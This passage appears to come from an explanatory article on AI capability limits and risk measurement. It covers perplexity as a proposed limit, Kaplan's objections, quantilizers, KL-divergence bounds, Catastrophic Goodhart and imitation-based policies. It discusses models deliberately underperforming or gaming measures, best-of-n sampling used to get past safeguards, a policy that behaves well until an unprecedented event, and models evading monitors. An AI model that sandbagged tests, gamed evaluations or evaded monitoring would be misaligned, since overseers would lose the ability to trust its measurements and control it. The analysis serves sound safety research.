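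The measurement may also be misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had tested on little text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

Broader measures of capability didn't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. This difference could explain why perplexity broke its trend and the Epoch index did not. They offered this as a hypothesis, in a note METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

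### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss measures only pretraining and misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

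| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

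Kaplan also objected that developers could game the measure by changing the training method or the test format to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, no matter how capable it is.

Even accurately reported losses can be hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 900 nats on the same passage, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200. Their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75 nats, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this discrepancy. But OpenAI and Anthropic also test on their own private code, so Kaplan considers only the slopes of their curves comparable.

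Kaplan's remaining objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) adds that companies could use the time spent waiting at a limit to find better training methods. Kaplan proposed also tracking overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

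Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using a measure of perplexity that doesn't depend on how a model divides text. Among models with the same perplexity, the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress would have continued under a fixed limit. Ivanov concludes that such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading private models, which is uncertain.

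Perplexity and release date together accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in these models' index scores. Perplexity therefore seems useful as one input to a capability rating, even though it is unreliable as a limit.

### Which objections apply to bits of optimization

Optimization power scores what the finished system achieves, however its developer trained it, so the objection about reinforcement learning doesn't apply. But if an evaluator uses each model's own base model as the baseline, better pretraining can lower the score. Suppose a new base model writes a program as fast as the coding agent's once in 64 tries instead of once in 4,096. An agent trained from it that returns an equally fast program scores 6 bits instead of 12. A rating over several years would need one fixed baseline, which would eventually succeed too rarely for an evaluator to sample any successes.

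The objection about gaming fully applies here. A company that wanted to stay below a limit could choose a stronger baseline or a coarser outcome space. A regulator could prevent this by fixing both, but the model could still deliberately underperform. If the agent returned a program that barely ranked in the fastest quarter of the original baseline, it would score 2 bits instead of 12.

A limit on bits would encourage companies to improve their models at whatever the chosen tasks leave out. It wouldn't favour reinforcement learning over pretraining, since gains from either could raise the score. Users could also add bits after the evaluation through best-of-n sampling. Perplexity has a similar gap, because it doesn't count the extra computing a model uses when it answers. A limit on either measure would therefore also have to specify how much computing a deployed model may use.

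## Judging whether a deployed model is dangerous

A highly capable model can be harmless and a weak one can be dangerous, although people often propose capability limits to prevent harm. A number of bits gives a firm guarantee about harm only when it limits how much more likely training has made each possible output.

### A cap on every output

Suppose no output is more than k times as likely under the deployed model as under its base model, so the density ratio never exceeds k. The probability of a harmful event is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs that cause it. If each of these grows by a factor of at most k, so does their sum:

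P(harm, deployed model) ≤ k × P(harm, base model)

If the base model responds to one in a trillion requests with a program that deletes the user's files, and k is 1,000, the deployed model does so for at most one in a billion. The evaluator doesn't need to know what the harmful programs look like or what the model is aiming at. The inequality also holds when an output only sometimes causes harm, as long as the same output is equally likely to cause harm whichever model wrote it.

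An output here means everything the model does in an episode. If an agent makes 20 decisions and the cap is 2 for each, the cap for the episode is 2²⁰, or about a million. The number of episodes also matters, because a risk of one in a billion per episode still allows an average of ten harmful events in ten billion episodes.

Optimization power doesn't determine k. An agent that picks at random from the fastest 1/4,096 of the base model's programs scores at least 12 bits and has a k of 4,096. An agent that always returns the same one of those programs also scores at least 12 bits, but its k is 2³⁰⁰ if the base model writes that program once in 2³⁰⁰ tries.

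A high average score rules out a small k. If a policy can make no output more than k times likelier, its highest possible average is log₂ k + 1.44 bits, which it reaches by filtering to the top 1/k. A policy that averages 12 bits must therefore make some output at least 1,500 times likelier.

### Quantilizers and best-of-n

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used such a cap to design a safer kind of optimizer in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, keeping their relative probabilities, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected harm from choosing from the top 10 per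 cent is therefore at most 10 times that of following the base distribution, and for the top 1 per cent it is at most 100 times.

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely, all the hidden harm might come from that action, and the expected harm would exceed the limit. The best method therefore makes the most useful actions 1/q times as likely and drops the rest. A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy, which ordinary training already includes as a penalty on KL divergence.

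One objection to systems that settle for a good enough result is that they might build a maximizer to do their job, since that would probably work. A quantilizer would rarely do this if the people whose behavior it is based on almost never do.

*When to use quantilization* explains that the guarantee assumes hidden effects are only harmful. Suppose half the base actions have a hidden benefit of a million and half have a hidden harm of a million. The average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer that keeps half the actions might keep exactly the harmful ones. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only copying the base distribution exactly gives any guarantee.

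MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend heavily on the base distribution and do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* adapts quantilization to choosing a whole policy for a series of decisions.

The same kind of limit applies to best-of-n, with k = n. It can return a harmful answer only if at least one of the n draws is harmful, and the chance of that is at most n times the base rate. This is true even if answers tie or the scoring rule gives harmful ones higher scores. Best-of-1,000 can therefore raise a one-in-a-trillion chance of a harmful answer to at most one in a billion.

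However, the base rate depends on the prompt. Angell and colleagues estimated a rate of 1.5 harmful answers in a thousand for one reworded request. At that rate, best-of-1,000 could return a harmful answer 78 per cent of the time. Some attackers use best-of-n to get harmful answers, and Beirami and colleagues cite studies in which it got past models' safeguards.

The guarantee is much less useful for models that have had further training. The largest density ratio, k, must be at least 2 to the power of the divergence in bits, because the divergence is an average of the ratio's logarithm. If a coding agent diverges from its base model by 60 bits, k is at least 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. The inequality then allows the agent to do with certainty anything the base model does more than once in 10¹⁸ episodes. An evaluator also can't establish that k is small by sampling, since the outputs with the largest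 ratios may be too rare to appear.

### What a small divergence allows

A limit on the average KL divergence doesn't keep rare events rare. Suppose the base model causes an event with probability ε, and a new policy raises this to δ but keeps everything else in proportion. The divergence is

δ log₂(δ/ε) + (1 − δ) log₂((1 − δ)/(1 − ε))

If an event's probability rises from one in a trillion to 1 per cent, the first term of the divergence is 0.01 × log₂(10¹⁰), or 0.33 bits, and the second is −0.01. The total is about 0.3 bits, although the event is now ten billion times more likely. The log ratio is 33 bits in the episodes where the event happens, but those are only 1 per cent of all episodes. If the base rate were one in 10²⁴, the divergence would still be only 0.7 bits.

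Setting the formula equal to 8.5 bits, the divergence of best-of-1,000, and solving for δ gives about 23 per cent.

| Policy | Divergence, in bits | Chance of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 in a trillion |
| Event raised to 1 per cent | 0.3 | 1 in 100 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 8.5 | at most 1 in a billion |
| Event raised as far as 8.5 bits allows | 8.5 | 23 in 100 |

A limit on KL divergence keeps impossible outcomes impossible, but it can allow very unlikely ones to become likely. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a limit keeps unlikely bad outcomes very unlikely. However, their own experiments allowed divergences of 10 and 20 nats, which could raise the probability of a one-in-a-trillion event to 39 and 74 per cent respectively.

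These figures show what a policy could do at a given divergence, not what training will produce. If training reaches the best trade-off between reward and a KL penalty with weight β, the resulting policy follows Cross and colleagues' exponential formula, with e^(reward/β) as the multiplier. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than e^(1/β) times likelier, which is about 148 times for β = 0.2. Real training may miss this optimum, and there is no such cap if rewards have no upper limit.

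### When the reward is sometimes very wrong

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied unlimited rewards in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They wrote the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is an error, and asked whether limiting the divergence protects V.

The answer depends on how often extreme values occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax) with a above 0. Suppose a policy raises the total probability of answers with a reward above a threshold t to 1/t. This increases the average reward by about 1 or more. The table gives the divergence for a heavy-tailed and a light-tailed base distribution.

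| Threshold t | If P(reward > t) is 1/t³ | If P(reward > t) is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 bits | 0.97 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.02 bits | 1.43 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00004 bits | 1.44 bits |

In the heavy-tailed case, Kwa and colleagues proved that a policy can reach any average reward with arbitrarily little divergence from the base model, by relying on rarer and more extreme rewards. If true utility is light-tailed, such a small divergence barely changes its average, so the reward can rise without limit while the policy is no more useful than the base model.

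"Catastrophic" here means that optimization brings no benefit, not that it causes a disaster. But Kwa and colleagues' theorems also apply to harm. If harm is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policy with almost no divergence from that model causes enormous harm on average. If harm is light-tailed, any policy with a small enough divergence causes about as much harm on average as the base model does.

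Filtering answers by reward isn't enough to make them useful either. Kwa and colleagues also considered a system that, like a quantilizer, accepts any answer whose reward is above a threshold. If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed and independent of utility, and some further conditions hold, the average utility falls back to the base model's as the threshold rises, because the accepted answers are the ones with the largest errors. The cap on the density ratio still limits harm in this case.

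Kwa and colleagues say that if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Independence lets the exponential formula act on utility and error separately, so lowering the penalty's weight, β, always raises average utility. However, this result requires thinner tails than their definition of "light-tailed" does. For example, if the error's tail is e^(−x), no optimal policy exists once β is 1 or less.

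It also matters whether the grader's errors are independent of the answers' true utility. In one counterexample, a grader makes large random errors on middling answers and none on very good or very bad ones. The errors average zero for every kind of answer, but the highest rewards go mostly to middling answers with large errors in their favor. As selection gets stronger, the average utility of the selected answers levels off instead of growing.

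They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by Meta's Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's rewards roughly followed a bell curve, which is light-tailed. A direct search for high-reward text found a sequence scoring 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Producing it 1 per cent of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 but add 13.35 nats of divergence from Llama, which was very unlikely to write it. Filtering would gain far more reward for the same divergence.

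These results suggest that heavy tails were not a problem for those two models, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Kwa and colleagues think the drop in gold score that Gao and colleagues found came from errors that depended on utility. Capping rewards prevents the heavy-tailed failure but can create another error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards may have no incentive to prefer a large loss to an enormous one.

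### Staying close to an imitation of people

A base model only imitates the people who wrote its training text, so a policy close to the model can still be far from the people. Suppose people never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The model is still an excellent imitation, because the people's divergence from it is only 0.0014 bits. Yet a policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

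Cohen and colleagues show that this gap can be large even for an ideal imitator. Their imitator considers every program that might predict people's actions, gives more weight to shorter programs, and updates the weights as it observes people. For each program, there is a longer one that acts identically until some event first happens and then maximizes reward. Before the event, the imitator has no observations that distinguish the two.

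If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the longer programs have at least 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the total weight. A policy that switches to maximizing reward at the event therefore diverges from the imitator by at most 100 bits over its whole lifetime, even if people would never behave that way. By the formula above, a policy that switches only 1 per cent of the time diverges by at most about 0.9 bits.

Observing people for longer helps very little. With more observations, the simplest event that is still unprecedented becomes more complex to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

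The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can build, so the researchers also ran an experiment with Mistral's language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and they trained another to play the teacher. They rewarded the teacher for how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. A specially designed network kept the teacher's total divergence from the original model within 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

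With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, since silence was likely to continue once it began. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more replies, and therefore more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less reliably.

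GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the original model to the 20-nat teacher in 89 per cent of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher in 85 per cent. In longer conversations with the same total divergence, the teacher was silent at least as often, although its divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that total divergence matters more than the average per token.

A silent teacher is unhelpful rather than dangerous. The experiment supports the idea that a policy can switch, with little penalty, to simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It doesn't test whether the highest-reward strategies are generally simple, which the argument also requires.

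Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It considers every plausible explanation of people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those explanations assigns to it. The remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. If one of the explanations is correct, any policy diverges from this imitator at least as much as it diverges from the people. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build the imitator and could not test the idea on a language model. Even with a perfect imitation of people, a limit on average divergence would rule out only what people never do, so something people do once in a trillion episodes could still become common.

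### What the bits leave out

An agent that finds a very fast program and an agent that hides a security flaw very well can get the same score. Each scores 12 bits if only one in 4,096 base-model programs does as well by the standard used to judge that agent. Whether a high score is welcome depends on the standard, and an evaluator who ranks programs by speed may not notice the flaw.

A dangerous model can also score low if the baseline is already harmful. Suppose a base model complies with half of all requests for dangerous instructions, and the deployed model complies with all of them. Each set of instructions then scores only 1 bit. The same behaviour would score about 20 bits if the baseline were a carefully trained model that complies with one request in a million.

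Opposition can also raise the score while making the harm rarer. Suppose an agent steals a protected file in half its runs when nobody is watching, while the baseline does so once in 1,024, so a theft scores 10 bits. With defenders present, the agent succeeds once in 1,000 runs and the baseline about once in a million. A theft now scores about 20 bits, although the defenders have made it 500 times rarer. The evaluator should report the success rates of both the agent and the baseline, and should test against opponents who adapt, because a real attacker or defender would.

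All of these figures are also reliable only if the system behaves in tests as it would in use. A model that deliberately underperforms gets a low score. Cohen and colleagues' policy is a harder case because it acts exactly like the imitator until the unprecedented event. Before then, even a perfectly accurate measurement would find no divergence.

### Tracking one system

Bits are more useful for noticing changes in a single system. A company could use the current version of its agent as the baseline and choose a ranking in advance, such as the number of accounts the agent opens during a run. If nothing has changed, the probability that a run scores b bits or more is at most 2^(−b). With a million runs a day, an alarm set at 20 bits would go off by chance at most about once a day, and one set at 27 bits at most about once every four months.

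A new kind of task could set off an alarm of this kind, as could a software update that opens extra accounts, so an alarm doesn't show that anything harmful has happened. But the company can use it to choose which few runs to read, and alarms from different months are comparable as long as the baseline, ranking and mix of tasks stay the same. If the company replaced the baseline with each new version, a slow increase might never trigger the alarm.

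The company can also compare the probabilities that the new and old versions give to the same answer. The chance that the old version produces an answer at least k times likelier under the new version is at most 1 in k. If the new version often produces answers a million times likelier than they were under the old one, its behavior has changed. Most such changes may be harmless, such as comments in a program, so people still need to read the answers.

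Effective empowerment rose when an agent typed valid credentials, so measuring it could provide another check for unusual gains in control. The estimates are too rough to decide whether a model is safe, but they could help people choose which records to inspect.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

A threshold for dangerous capability is defined by what a model would enable someone to do. For example, a company may want to know whether its model would help a novice make a biological weapon. An evaluator can compare novices who use the model with novices who don't. This resembles a measurement against a baseline, but the gain in bits doesn't show how dangerous the model is.

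Suppose the model makes novices four times as likely to succeed, a gain of 2 bits. The table shows how many extra successes this would produce if 10,000 people tried.

| Success rate without the model | Success rate with it | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 4 in a million | 0.03 |
| 1 in 64 | 1 in 16 | 469 |
| 1 in 4 | certain | 7,500 |

A threshold of 2 bits would treat all three models alike. To judge the danger, a company also needs the two success rates, the number of people likely to try and the damage each success could do.

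Perplexity, which Pachocki proposed as a basis for shared limits, doesn't measure harm either. It can still serve as an early warning because loss, as Kaplan notes, can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research is more directly relevant to Kaplan's stated aim of preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight.

According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks such measures could support a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wants companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

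Of the measures that Pachocki and Kaplan name, the ability to evade monitoring would be the easiest to express as optimization power. If a new model evades a monitor once in four attempts and the previous model did so once in 4,096, each success counts as 12 bits, measured against the previous model's success rate. That is a good reason to investigate what changed, but the decision to deploy the new model should depend on its one-in-four success rate and on what it could do while unmonitored.
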